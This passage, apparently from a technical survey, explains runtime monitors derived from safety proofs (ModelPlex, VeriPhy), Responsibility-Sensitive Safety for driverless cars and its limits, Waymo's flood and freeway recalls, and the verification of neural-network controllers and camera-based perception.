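The model monitor detects the rain only after the level has passed the limit. A prediction monitor prevents this by letting a command through only if the flow is within the tightened limit for rain, (m − x)/ε − δ, which is 0.4 litres per second here. To get this limit, the engineer keeps the ideal equation x′ = f for the safety proof and accounts for the deviation over one cycle only. If the controller commands a flow of 0.4, the level after a second of rain is exactly 10.0 litres. The model predicts 9.9, so the model monitor raises its alarm while the level is at the limit but not over it. A fallback that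 drains one litre per second then brings the level down to 9.1 a second later, even with the rain.

Mitsch and Platzer tried the controller and model monitors in a simulation of a smaller tank, with a capacity of 1 and a deliberately unsafe controller that acted every two seconds. After four seconds, the controller issued a command for too much inflow. The controller monitor rejected it, and the fallback drained some water. From the twelfth to the fourteenth second, an extra inflow of 0.05 per second entered the tank. At the fourteenth second, the model monitor detected this disturbance, which a monitor that checked only the controller would have missed. The tank stayed safe because the disturbance was small.

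### Deriving a monitor from a proof

It would be easy to write these checks by hand and get one wrong. ModelPlex uses the theorem prover to derive them from the model. It starts from a formula of the form ⟨α⟩P:

⟨(choose ; test ; reset ; flow)∗⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺).

The letters with a plus sign stand for the new values, and the plain letters at the start of the run for the old ones. The formula is true if some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. A computer on a pump can't check it in this form, since it would have to search through all possible runs. The prover therefore simplifies it in advance:

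- It replaces the loop with a single cycle. This makes the monitor stricter, because it then rejects a pair of measurements that only several cycles could explain.
- The command that chooses a flow becomes "there is a flow f", and the test adds −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
- The solution x + f·t replaces the differential equation, together with "there is a duration of at most ε".
- The new measurements supply the unknown flow and duration, f⁺ and t⁺.

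What remains is arithmetic:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

The prover can't prove this formula, because it is false for most pairs of measurements. The part left unproved is the monitor, which the machine's computer evaluates on the measured values in every cycle. The steps that led to it prove that whenever the monitor is true, the model has a run consistent with the measurements. If the machine starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes the monitor, then every measured state satisfies the safety property.

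The derivation avoids some easy mistakes. For example, someone who reads the command t := 0 in the model might write t⁺ = 0 into the monitor, although the stopwatch has been running since that reset. The resulting formulas take little computation to evaluate. The tank's controller monitor contains 12 operators, and one for an obstacle-avoiding ground robot contains 108. Prediction monitors took more work. Mitsch and Platzer's evaluation includes one only for the tank, and 31 of the 135 proof steps for that monitor were manual.

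### What the monitors still assume

ModelPlex replaces the adequacy assumption with weaker ones, including a limit on how far the system can deviate from the model between two measurements. Suppose that the rim of the tank is exactly at 10 litres, the level is 9.5, and over the next second the valve lets in half a litre while somebody tips in another litre from a bucket. The surplus runs over the side, the float reads 10.0 as predicted, and the model monitor passes. A prediction monitor with δ = 0.1 would not have helped, because the bucket added ten times as much as it allows for. Without a limit, the real system might be, in Mitsch and Platzer's words, "infinitely far off from the model". The monitors would still detect deviations that are visible in the measurements, but the fallback would only be a best effort.

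The sensors must also be accurate, although monitoring makes part of this assumption unnecessary. If the float sticks at 9.5 litres while water flows in, the model monitor raises an alarm after one second, because the reading is still 9.5 when the model predicts 10.0. But the monitor does not detect a float that always reads 0.3 litres too low.

Finally, the fallback has to work from the state in which it takes over, and its proof depends on a model too. Suppose the alarm goes off because the controller ordered the tank to drain and the level didn't fall. The outlet is probably blocked, so a fallback that opens the outlet achieves nothing. Similarly, while the car cruises, its measurements fit the model equally well whether its brakes can manage 8 metres per second squared or only 4. A monitor tests only the parts of the model that the run has used, and a fallback often depends on a part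 that hasn't been used yet.

### Sensors with errors

A monitor that demands x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ exactly would raise an alarm in almost every cycle of a real tank. Mitsch and Platzer therefore put the expected errors into the model. They let the reading differ from the level by up to u, the valve deliver up to d times the commanded flow, and the clock run slow by a fraction c. The rule for filling becomes

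f ≤ (m − reading − u)·(1 − c)/(d·ε).

With a reading of 9.5 litres, u = 0.1, d = 1.1 and c = 0.01, the controller may let in 0.36 litres per second instead of 0.5. The monitor then reacts only to deviations beyond u, d and c.

Sensor error also changes what a monitor can conclude, because it never has access to the true level. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), the monitor checks whether any true values close enough to two successive readings would fit the model. Slow drift can therefore go undetected. Suppose the valve is shut, the float is accurate to 0.1 litres, and rain adds 0.1 litres per second. Two readings of a constant level can differ by 0.2 litres through sensor error alone, so a monitor that compares only successive readings passes every reading.

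Their solution is to keep a running estimate. The monitor stores the range of levels that would explain all the readings so far and narrows it with each new one:

| Time | Reading | Levels that fit this reading | Levels that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.0 | 8.9 to 9.1 | 8.9 to 9.1 |
| 1 second | 9.1 | 9.0 to 9.2 | 9.0 to 9.1 |
| 2 seconds | 9.2 | 9.1 to 9.3 | 9.1 only |
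| 3 seconds | 9.3 | 9.2 to 9.4 | None, so the alarm goes off |

Without the estimate, the level can drift from the model's prediction by as much as 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps, where Δ is the sensor's accuracy. For this float, that is 2 litres after nine seconds, which the controller would need a safety margin to cover. The method still assumes that no reading is wrong by more than Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on other software to ensure this by combining several sensors and discarding outliers.

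### From the proof to machine code

A bug in the monitor would invalidate the safety argument. ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers, but a chip calculates with a limited number of digits. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closed this gap with a chain of proofs linking a hybrid system to an executable file.

Bohrer and colleagues use the example of a robot in a corridor. It may drive at any speed up to V if the distance d to the nearest obstacle is at least ε·V, the furthest it can travel before the controller acts again. Otherwise it has to stop. With V = 0.5 metres per second and ε = 0.2 seconds, it needs 10 centimetres of clearance. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, which they consider accurate enough because the robot drives slowly and brakes well.

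The chain has these links:

1. An engineer proves the model safe in KeYmaera X.
2. KeYmaera X generates a "sandbox", a program that runs the unverified controller, checks each command and replaces bad ones with the fallback, which stops the robot. The sandbox also checks each new measurement against the plant model and signals an error if it doesn't fit.
3. Interval arithmetic replaces the real numbers. The program stores two machine numbers with the exact value between them, and a comparison succeeds only if it holds for the whole interval. If d is somewhere between 9.99 and 10.01 centimetres, the check fails and the robot stops, which is always allowed.
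4. A verified compiler, CakeML, turns the result into machine code.

No single theorem prover could handle all of this, so the chain passes through KeYmaera X, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4. Bohrer and colleagues list several things a user still has to trust, including the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines of code), a small handwritten parser, the programs that solve the arithmetic, and the memory separation that stops the unverified controller from overwriting the sandbox. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project summary, reports tests on a ground robot with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and in the AirSim simulator. The chain can't prove that the corridor behaves like the model, so the sandbox has to check this using the measurements.

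### A quadrotor in the wind

Fisac and colleagues built a different kind of monitor for a four-rotor drone that was learning to fly. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), they use a reachability calculation to find a safe set, the states from which a safety controller can keep the drone away from the floor and ceiling despite any disturbance within an assumed bound. The learning controller can do anything while the drone is inside the set. The safety controller takes over at the edge, or earlier if the measured disturbance casts doubt on the bound.

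On the real drone, the method modeled only vertical flight. In one flight the drone began learning in mid-air with an untrained controller. In another it started with a cautious model, measured the disturbance as it flew, and gradually enlarged its safe set. Both controllers ran on a laptop connected to the drone by radio, so the protection also depended on the radio link. Fisac and colleagues presented the flights as illustrations, and a few flights can't show how often such a system would fail.

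They also tested the drone with a fan that created wind the model did not include. According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), the drone retreated to a smaller part of its safe set in that test instead of recalculating the set. A tank controller could do the same by lowering its limit from 10 litres to 9 as soon as the level rises faster than predicted. This is quick because it needs no new reachability calculation, but the 2021 paper calls the result overly conservative. An alarm shows that the model is wrong, but not whether the error is dangerous. In the paper's own simulation, a fan on the ground blows upwards. Once the program had recalculated the safe set from the new data, the drone could fly low again, because the wind was pushing it away from the ground.

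### False alarms and late alarms

Every false alarm interrupts the machine's work, and the number of false alarms depends on how much error the monitor tolerates. In the 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer simulated 100 runs of 50 control cycles each, with random disturbances and sensor errors. For the tank, the monitor passed 93 per cent of the cycles that fitted the model, and 94 per cent of the cycles it passed did fit. For a model of train control, the figures were 98 and 100 per cent. If the tank's controller acted every second, a 7 per cent false alarm rate would mean about four false alarms a minute. Tolerating more error would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real deviations and the controller would need a larger margin. The missed deviations in the simulation weren't necessarily dangerous, because a controller that allows for sensor error keeps some distance from the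 limit.

Designers sometimes switch a monitor off where false alarms are most common, as they did with the height limit for TCAS commands.

Whether an alarm comes too late depends on what caused it. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system can always recover from a bad command, because the monitor can discard it before it has any effect. For a deviation in the plant, they prove only that the fallback would have kept the machine safe if it had taken over when the deviation began, but the monitor can't detect the deviation until the next measurement. Platzer's response therefore depends on the cause. An alarm about the starting conditions turns the machine off, an alarm about a command overrides that command, and an alarm about the plant triggers the best fallback available, which may not be good enough.

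### Machines that cannot stop

The robot in the corridor is easy to protect because it can stop at any time, and a stationary robot hits nothing. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that stays safe for as long as necessary. The 2018 paper gives an example in which two aircraft fly at constant speed and the ownship can either fly straight on or circle. In the model, the ownship may do either only if a condition on the other aircraft's position and direction guarantees that they won't collide. The circle works as a fallback only if the ownship enters it early enough and the other aircraft keeps flying straight. If the alarm goes off because the other aircraft has started to turn, the proof that the circle is safe no longer applies.

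Some designs make people the fallback, as Boeing's MCAS did. The pilots had a harder task than a fallback controller usually has, because they took over after the stabiliser had moved.

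## Open environments: other drivers, road surfaces and weather

A driverless car works in an open environment, meaning one whose participants and conditions nobody can list in advance. It may encounter other drivers, cyclists, police officers, floods and fallen trees. A water tank is simpler, and a careful engineer can list most of what might happen to it by considering its pipe, its outlet and the weather.

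Uncertain parameters are easier to handle than an open environment. An engineer can measure the error in the tank's imprecise valve and include it in the proof as a fixed disturbance bound. In an open environment, the model may have no variable or parameter for whatever causes a failure. Widening the model's range of road friction, for example, does not account for a police officer who waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

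The other participants also react to the machine. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives this as a reason not to rely on simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of a car's driving software almost perfectly. Engineers then change the software, and with probability one in a hundred million the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include drivers who get confused in this way, because the old version never confused anyone. So a simulator that was accurate for the old software may not be accurate for the new version.

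An engineer could try to prove a car safe whatever other drivers do, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for an aircraft avoiding an intruder with limited acceleration. Their approach works if the aircraft has enough room and is agile enough, but cars on a motorway are too close together. A car 1.5 metres away in the next lane that swerves towards its neighbour at 3 metres per second squared reaches it in one second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with others in front, behind and on both sides can do nothing to rule out a collision, and that forbidding it to get into that position would amount to keeping it parked.

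### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues work at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers don't prepare for everything that others could do. They assume a reasonable worst case, and RSS turns such assumptions into numbers. It formalises five rules:

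1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others don't give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

The rule about the car in front becomes a formula for the following distance. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower needs some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. Let v be the follower's speed, u the front car's speed and ρ the response time. Let a be the follower's greatest acceleration while it responds, b the least braking it then applies, and B the hardest braking of the front car. The smallest safe gap is

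vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which counts in the follower's favour.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 1 second and a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The follower covers 31 metres while it responds and another 32²/12 = 85 metres while it brakes. The front car stops in 900/16 = 56 metres, so the gap has to be 60 metres. The table shows what happens to a follower that keeps this gap when one of the numbers is wrong.

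| What is different | Gap needed | Result with a gap of 60 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 metres | The follower stops just in time |
| The front car brakes at 10 instead of 8 | 71 metres | A crash at 42 km/h |
| The follower responds after 2 seconds | 104 metres | A crash at 83 km/h |
| The front car hits something and stops dead | 116 metres | A crash at 94 km/h |
| The follower brakes at 3 instead of 6 | 145 metres | A crash at 81 km/h |

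The proof that the rule works resembles the one for collision advisories because it needs to consider only the worst permitted behaviour of each car. RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the formula requires. The follower must then make the "proper response", which is to accelerate by no more than a for up to ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A rear-end crash can only happen in a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins from a safe gap, so a follower that responds properly as soon as the situation becomes dangerous stops in time. The invariant is therefore that the gap is safe or the follower is already responding properly.

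RSS also defines a safe sideways distance for roads with several lanes. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting, and a car that closes in from behind has to brake.

### What the theorems promise

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a following car that responds properly never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than B or drive backwards. They also prove that no collisions happen on a road with parallel lanes if every car responds properly at all times. If some cars don't, they can still hit a car that follows all the rules.

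In Zave and Jackson's terms, RSS changes the requirement R from "the car has no collisions" to "the car causes no collisions". K, which should state what is true of the world, now also includes statements about how other people ought to drive. For example, a regulator might sensibly adopt the rule that no driver brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, but the driver in front may still brake harder.

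The fifth rule covers drivers who break the other rules. If a neighbouring car keeps drifting over, the RSS car has to brake or move aside, as long as this doesn't violate its duties to anyone else. It plans this manoeuvre assuming that the offending car will keep moving as it does now, so the manoeuvre may fail if the other driver does something different.

Someone also has to choose the values. A larger B makes the assumption about the front car more reliable but lengthens the gap. If B is infinite, the follower has to treat every car ahead as stationary. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 30 metres per second, each lane carries about 1,660 cars an hour if the gap is 60 metres, but only about 890 if it is 116 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as B, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

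### Brakes, slopes and ice

Koopman, Osyk and Weast checked the following-distance formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), as part of a joint project to validate and improve RSS. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the research and employed Weast.

Koopman and colleagues found a case that the formula doesn't cover, and they add a correction for it. The original proof compares the places where the two cars stop, which is sufficient only if the front car brakes harder than the follower. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use that condition in their proof but leave it out of the stated result. Suppose a car that brakes at b = 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that brakes at B = 4 m/s², both travelling at 30 metres per second. The formula gives 31 + 64 − 112.5 = −17.5 metres, so any gap counts as safe. But in the second before the car responds, it covers 31 metres and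 the lorry only 28. The car is then 6 metres per second faster and gains another 4.5 metres before its stronger braking makes the speeds equal. It therefore hits the lorry unless it started at least 7.5 metres behind, although its calculated stopping point is well behind the lorry's.

The remaining difficulties concern the numbers in the formula. Braking depends on the road as well as the car, because friction between the tyres and the surface limits the braking force. On a downhill slope, gravity also works against the brakes. If the coefficient of friction is 0.1, as it can be on ice, and the road falls by 10 per cent, friction and gravity cancel, and a car with locked wheels keeps its speed.

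Cornering also uses friction, which leaves less for braking. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 30 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared. If its tyres can provide 7.5 in total, it has √(7.5² − 4.5²) = 6 left for braking. On a wet road where they provide only 5, it has about 2.2 left, which is less than in the last row of the table above.

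The follower also has to know how hard the front car can brake. Most cars can't brake at more than 1g, about 9.8 metres per second squared, but Koopman and colleagues note that this limit probably doesn't hold for every car on public roads. Some owners fit better brakes or tyres, and braking also depends on the strength of the driver's leg. The follower's own brakes may be worse than expected because they are hot, worn or wet from a puddle. Measuring a road's average friction isn't enough either, because in snow the front car may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

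Some events violate the assumptions even if all the measurements are correct. A boulder may fall onto the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes could, or a lorry may spill its load, as in the real spill of slime eels that Koopman and colleagues cite. The front car may also swerve to reveal a stationary one. If it swerves 20 metres before the stationary car, a follower 60 metres behind a front car 5 metres long has 85 metres to stop but needs 116.

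Another example is a valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and part of the way up the other. The follower, which has kept a large gap, reaches the ice and slides down as well. The front car then slides back and hits the follower. To guard against this everywhere, drivers would have to keep about a kilometre apart, even on a warm summer day.

### Why some assumption about others is unavoidable

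Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, defends RSS while acknowledging many of its limits. He notes that a car surrounded by others cannot guarantee its own safety whatever it does, so any proof of future safety in traffic has to assume something about the other drivers. Making such assumptions is therefore not a fault specific to RSS, and critics have to show that different ones would be better.

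Hasuo compares the five rules to a contract that each driver must keep and may rely on the others to keep. Every RSS rule for a particular situation therefore needs two proofs, one that the proper response avoids a collision if the others keep the contract, and one that the response itself complies with the contract. The second is only an informal argument so far, because the contract is worded informally.

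The contract also explains why a proof may leave out very unlikely events. Hasuo excludes the case where a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly, because the follower would not be to blame for the crash. He excludes another driver cutting in recklessly for the same reason. This is a good argument about liability, and he expects manufacturers to benefit from knowing where their responsibility ends. The argument doesn't help the passengers, though, because they are hurt just as badly whoever is to blame.

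But a car may be able to brake harder than the theorem assumes. Hasuo defines b as the hardest comfortable braking and quotes values from another study: ρ = 0.3 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². At 30 metres per second, these values give a gap of 70 metres. If the front car stops instantly and the follower then brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs only 68 metres, so it would still avoid a collision. On a wet road where the tyres can manage at most 4 m/s², it has no such reserve. Koopman and colleagues define b as the least braking the follower is capable of, so their definition doesn't guarantee any reserve.

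Hasuo also says that RSS is far from a proof for a complete car. Each rule covers one kind of situation, such as following in a single lane, and a full proof would need rules covering every moment of every journey. Nobody has such a set of rules, and the number of situations is huge. He thinks the work is still worthwhile because a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow. The theorems do stay proved, but the values of b and B have to be right for each new generation of cars and tyres.

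Until the list is complete, he suggests using RSS in a Simplex architecture. The monitor checks the conditions of the available rules, and the fallback controller carries out the proper responses. In a situation that no rule covers, the unverified controller drives without a safety proof. How much of the driving the proofs cover then depends on which situations the car meets, and people can find this out only by driving.

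### Dividing the operating domain

Designers usually restrict a driverless car to certain roads, weather and speeds, which make up its operational design domain. This can make a proof's assumptions more plausible, since a car that never leaves a warm, flat city will rarely encounter ice on a hill. But the worst case within a large domain is still very bad.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the domain into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs, and proving a safe distance for each. The car's software switches between regions as conditions change. In their example, both cars travel at 25 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 0.3g. The table gives some of the distances in metres.

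| Front car's braking | Follower brakes at 0.05–0.1g | Follower brakes at 0.3–0.4g | Follower brakes at 0.6–1.0g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3g | 621 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695 | 100 | 41 |
| Over 1g | 727 | 132 | 72 |

Each figure is the worst case within its region. The bottom row has no upper limit on the front car's braking, so the follower has to allow for a car that stops instantly. A single proof for the whole domain would require a gap of 727 metres everywhere, whereas dividing the domain lets the car follow at 41 metres on a good road.

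A car can now be in danger because its software has chosen the wrong region. For example, the software might choose the region with a 41-metre following distance when the car is on a patch of ice, where its tyres manage only 0.1–0.3g and it needs 338 metres. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty remains, but argue that it is in a more useful form, because the proofs stay strict and the only doubt is whether the region fits the road. They reject fixing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, because that hides the uncertainty inside the proof.

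Their regions can also reflect knowledge that is not in the formula. If a ball rolls into the street, the software should switch to a very slow region, because a child may follow it. Near freezing, it should treat a bridge as icy before any sensor detects ice. The car can occasionally test its own brakes to check that it is still in the right region, and engineers can test the worst case of each region on a track. For conditions outside every region, they recommend a defensive mode, which in most cases would bring the car to a stop. They leave the mathematics of choosing a region from such evidence to future work.

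### Who notices that the machine has left its domain

The defensive mode works only if something detects that the car has left its domain. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), a report published after a specialist workshop, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the challenges. One of its case studies is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Engineers only partly know how the vehicle moves in ocean currents, so they include that uncertainty in reachability calculations while it operates.

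Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, go further and adapt the controller itself. They tried their method, SAVE, on a simplified simulation of an uncrewed ship among crewed vessels. It works as follows:

1. Before the ship sails, engineers divide its domain into a grid of situations, such as "few vessels of type A, many of type B, a short time to collision".
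2. Tests provide the probability that each situation leads to each of the others or to a failure. The result is a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities.
3. During the voyage, software updates these probabilities from what the ship encounters.
4. A program calculates the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations.
5. If that probability is too high, the software blocks the most dangerous situation, so that the ship makes a crash stop instead of carrying on from there. It then calculates again.

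In 14 of 20 variants with disturbances that made the original controller break its requirements, SAVE found a controller that met them. The guarantee is that the updated Markov chain meets the requirements, which were very loose in this trial. The probability of a near-collision within 50 situations had to be below 0.95. If every situation carried the same risk, a controller with a 5.8 per cent chance of a near-collision in each would be at that limit.

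The blocking step is also questionable because it removes every way out of the blocked situation from the model, including the ways that lead to a collision. The calculated risk therefore falls whether or not a stopped ship is safe. The tank model whose runs ended before the overflow had the same fault. The disturbances in the trial changed how often known situations followed one another, but a kind of event missing from the grid has no state in the chain. Vázquez and colleagues note that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its domain, and they call their results preliminary.

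### A flooded road in Texas

A car can also detect a hazard and still respond badly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains such a case, which the driverless taxi company Waymo described to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The software detected water that might be impassable, slowed the car and drove on. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), citing a local newspaper, reports that a creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

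The Waymo car slowed down, which is a reasonable response to a puddle, but it floated away. None of the five rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would have helped, since they concern other road users. Waymo's report doesn't mention a formal proof, but a proof about following distances would have remained correct despite the accident.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected systems. On the day of the incident, it applied an interim remedy that narrowed the conditions in which the cars may operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This is Lee's approach of making the thing fit the model, and it moves part of the detection from the car to the people and forecasts that determine where it may go. Koopman and colleagues had warned that a weather service becomes safety-critical as soon as a car relies on it.

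Closed motorway lanes proved harder to exclude. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after its software failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, and that it paused freeway rides in four cities to improve the software. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the next day a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. These failures show that fixing the cases already seen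 was not enough, but they don't prove that the list of possible road closures is endless, because the corrections may have been poor.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the recalls that followed, which appear to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other is for cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. It also says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both claims are consistent with the recalls, because an average over all journeys gives little weight to rare situations such as a closed lane or a flooded road.

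## Learned perception, learned controllers and learned world models

A driverless car detects floods, closed lanes and police officers largely through its cameras, and the software that interprets the images usually contains neural networks. A neural network is a formula with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting the formula to examples. Engineers also train networks to choose commands and to predict how the surroundings will change.

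Learning a model from data hides its assumptions. The tank's equation x′ = f assumes that no rain falls in, and a careful reader can notice this. A network trained on the tank's records from a dry summer would make the same assumption, but nobody could find it by reading the weights. The engineers could state only a vaguer assumption, such as that the coming months will resemble the recorded ones.

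How much harm this does depends on which part of the system is learned from data. A learned controller belongs to S, Zave and Jackson's symbol for how the machine behaves, and engineers can list all its weights. A learned model of a camera or of traffic belongs to K, because it is meant to describe the world.

### Controllers and rounding errors

Most networks that researchers verify are built from units that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which units output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of zero and nonzero outputs, so verifiers rule out many patterns at a time or calculate a range for each unit's output that is slightly wider than the true range.

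Neural network verification proves statements of the form "for every input in this range, the output lies in that range", like the properties that Guy Katz and colleagues proved for single ACAS Xu networks. Engineers then combine these results with the plant's equations, one control cycle at a time. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this for a simulated car that brakes behind a stopped one. The fastest took 0.13 seconds for each set of starting states and the slowest took 149 seconds, but the fastest method's bounds on the car's safety margin were nearly ten times as wide.

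Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but chips round numbers. In single precision, a common format for networks, the next representable number after 100,000,000 is 100,000,008, so a chip that adds 1 to 100,000,000 gets 100,000,000 again. Suppose a small network passes on a braking demand x between 0 and 1 by adding 100,000,000 in one unit and subtracting it in the next. In exact arithmetic the output is x, so a verifier can prove that full demand produces full braking. On the chip the output is always 0, so the car never brakes.

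Zombori and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that rounding errors can hide a backdoor deliberately built into a neural network. The backdoor makes the network behave differently when a certain pattern appears in its input, and a leading verifier missed it completely. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard gave a method for finding inputs to an already trained network that contradict a verifier's claims about it, without tampering with the network.

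Engineers can account for rounding errors by including them in the proof, as VeriPhy does for its monitors. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by running the ACAS Xu networks on every rounded input instead of analyzing the networks' formulas, which works if the aircraft's chip rounds the same way as theirs. Both are remedies for S, but neither helps if the input is a camera image, because the proof must then also specify which images the controller will receive.

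### A substitute for the camera

A safety certificate for a camera-guided car has to account for a loop. The car's state affects the camera image, a neural network computes a command from the image, and the command changes the state. Engineers have the network and equations for how the command changes the state, but they have no equation that gives the image from the car's distance and speed. The image also depends on light, paint, shadows and dirt on the lens.

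In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Sydney Katz and three colleagues studied a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They replaced the camera with a second network, a generator trained to produce a plausible image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus some random numbers that account for everything else in the picture. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that turns a position and heading into a steering command, so ordinary verification tools can handle it. They used it to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

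The proof by Katz and colleagues covers only the images that their generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce a runway with a long skid mark beside the centre line, the proof doesn't cover what the aircraft does when its camera records one. They therefore also measured how much of the space of plausible images the generator captured. That measurement is evidence for K, but it is only as good as the collection of images they compared the generator with.

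Geng and colleagues set out to remove a problem that the random numbers cause. A reachability program works with a range of states, so it needs a range for every pixel of the image and has to allow for every value the random numbers can take. The ranges then include many images that no camera would take, and the errors compound from step to step, as they do with the crude enclosures of the tank.

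Geng and colleagues' generator uses no random numbers, so it produces exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state. They decided which pixels matter by covering one patch of an image at a time and measuring how much the controller's command changed. During training, they gave those pixels more weight and penalised any difference between the commands that the original and generated images produced. They call the result a world model, although it predicts only images and the equations of motion are still written by hand.

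They also divided the starting states into small cells and kept splitting the cells that the program could not decide. The table compares their generator with an older kind that uses random numbers. The deviation is the average difference between runs with the original camera and runs with the generator, as a percentage of each variable's range. The last column gives the share of starting states for which the program ran out of time before proving that the requirement was met or broken.

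| System | Deviation with the older generator | Deviation with the new one | Starting states left undecided with the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 5.49% | 0.80% | 8.2% |
| Car climbing a hill | 3.52% | 0.07% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 0.13% | 0.08% | 4.3% |
| Braking car | 5.26% | 4.45% | 55.6% |

The braking car starts between 6 and 8 metres from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and the analysis covers two seconds. This set of starting states is far more useful than the quadcopter's square of 0.02 millimetres, but the analysis left more than half of it undecided. The camera in the comparison was also simulated, using CARLA for the braking car and a set of standard test problems for the rest, so the deviations in the table don't include the difference between a simulator and a road.

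Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop that includes the generator, and they leave the transfer to a real system for future work. They suggest a statistical bound on the deviation, which Qin and colleagues calculate with conformal prediction. For the braking car, the average deviation is already more than 4 per cent, and the proof would need a margin for the worst case.

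The way they train the generator also ties it to one controller. When they made the penalty on commands a thousand times heavier than usual, the images became several times less accurate, but the runs hardly changed. They acknowledge that the generator was then fitting the controller rather than the camera. An engineer who retrains the controller can't assume the old generator is still good enough.

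### Perception contracts

Another approach leaves images out of the proof. Perception software turns each image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a perception contract limits how wrong those numbers may be. For each true state, the contract gives the set of estimates that the software may return. It has to meet two conditions, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call conformance and correctness:

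- Conformance: in every state and in all the conditions the contract covers, the software's estimate is in the set.
- Correctness: if the estimate is in the set, the controller keeps the system safe.

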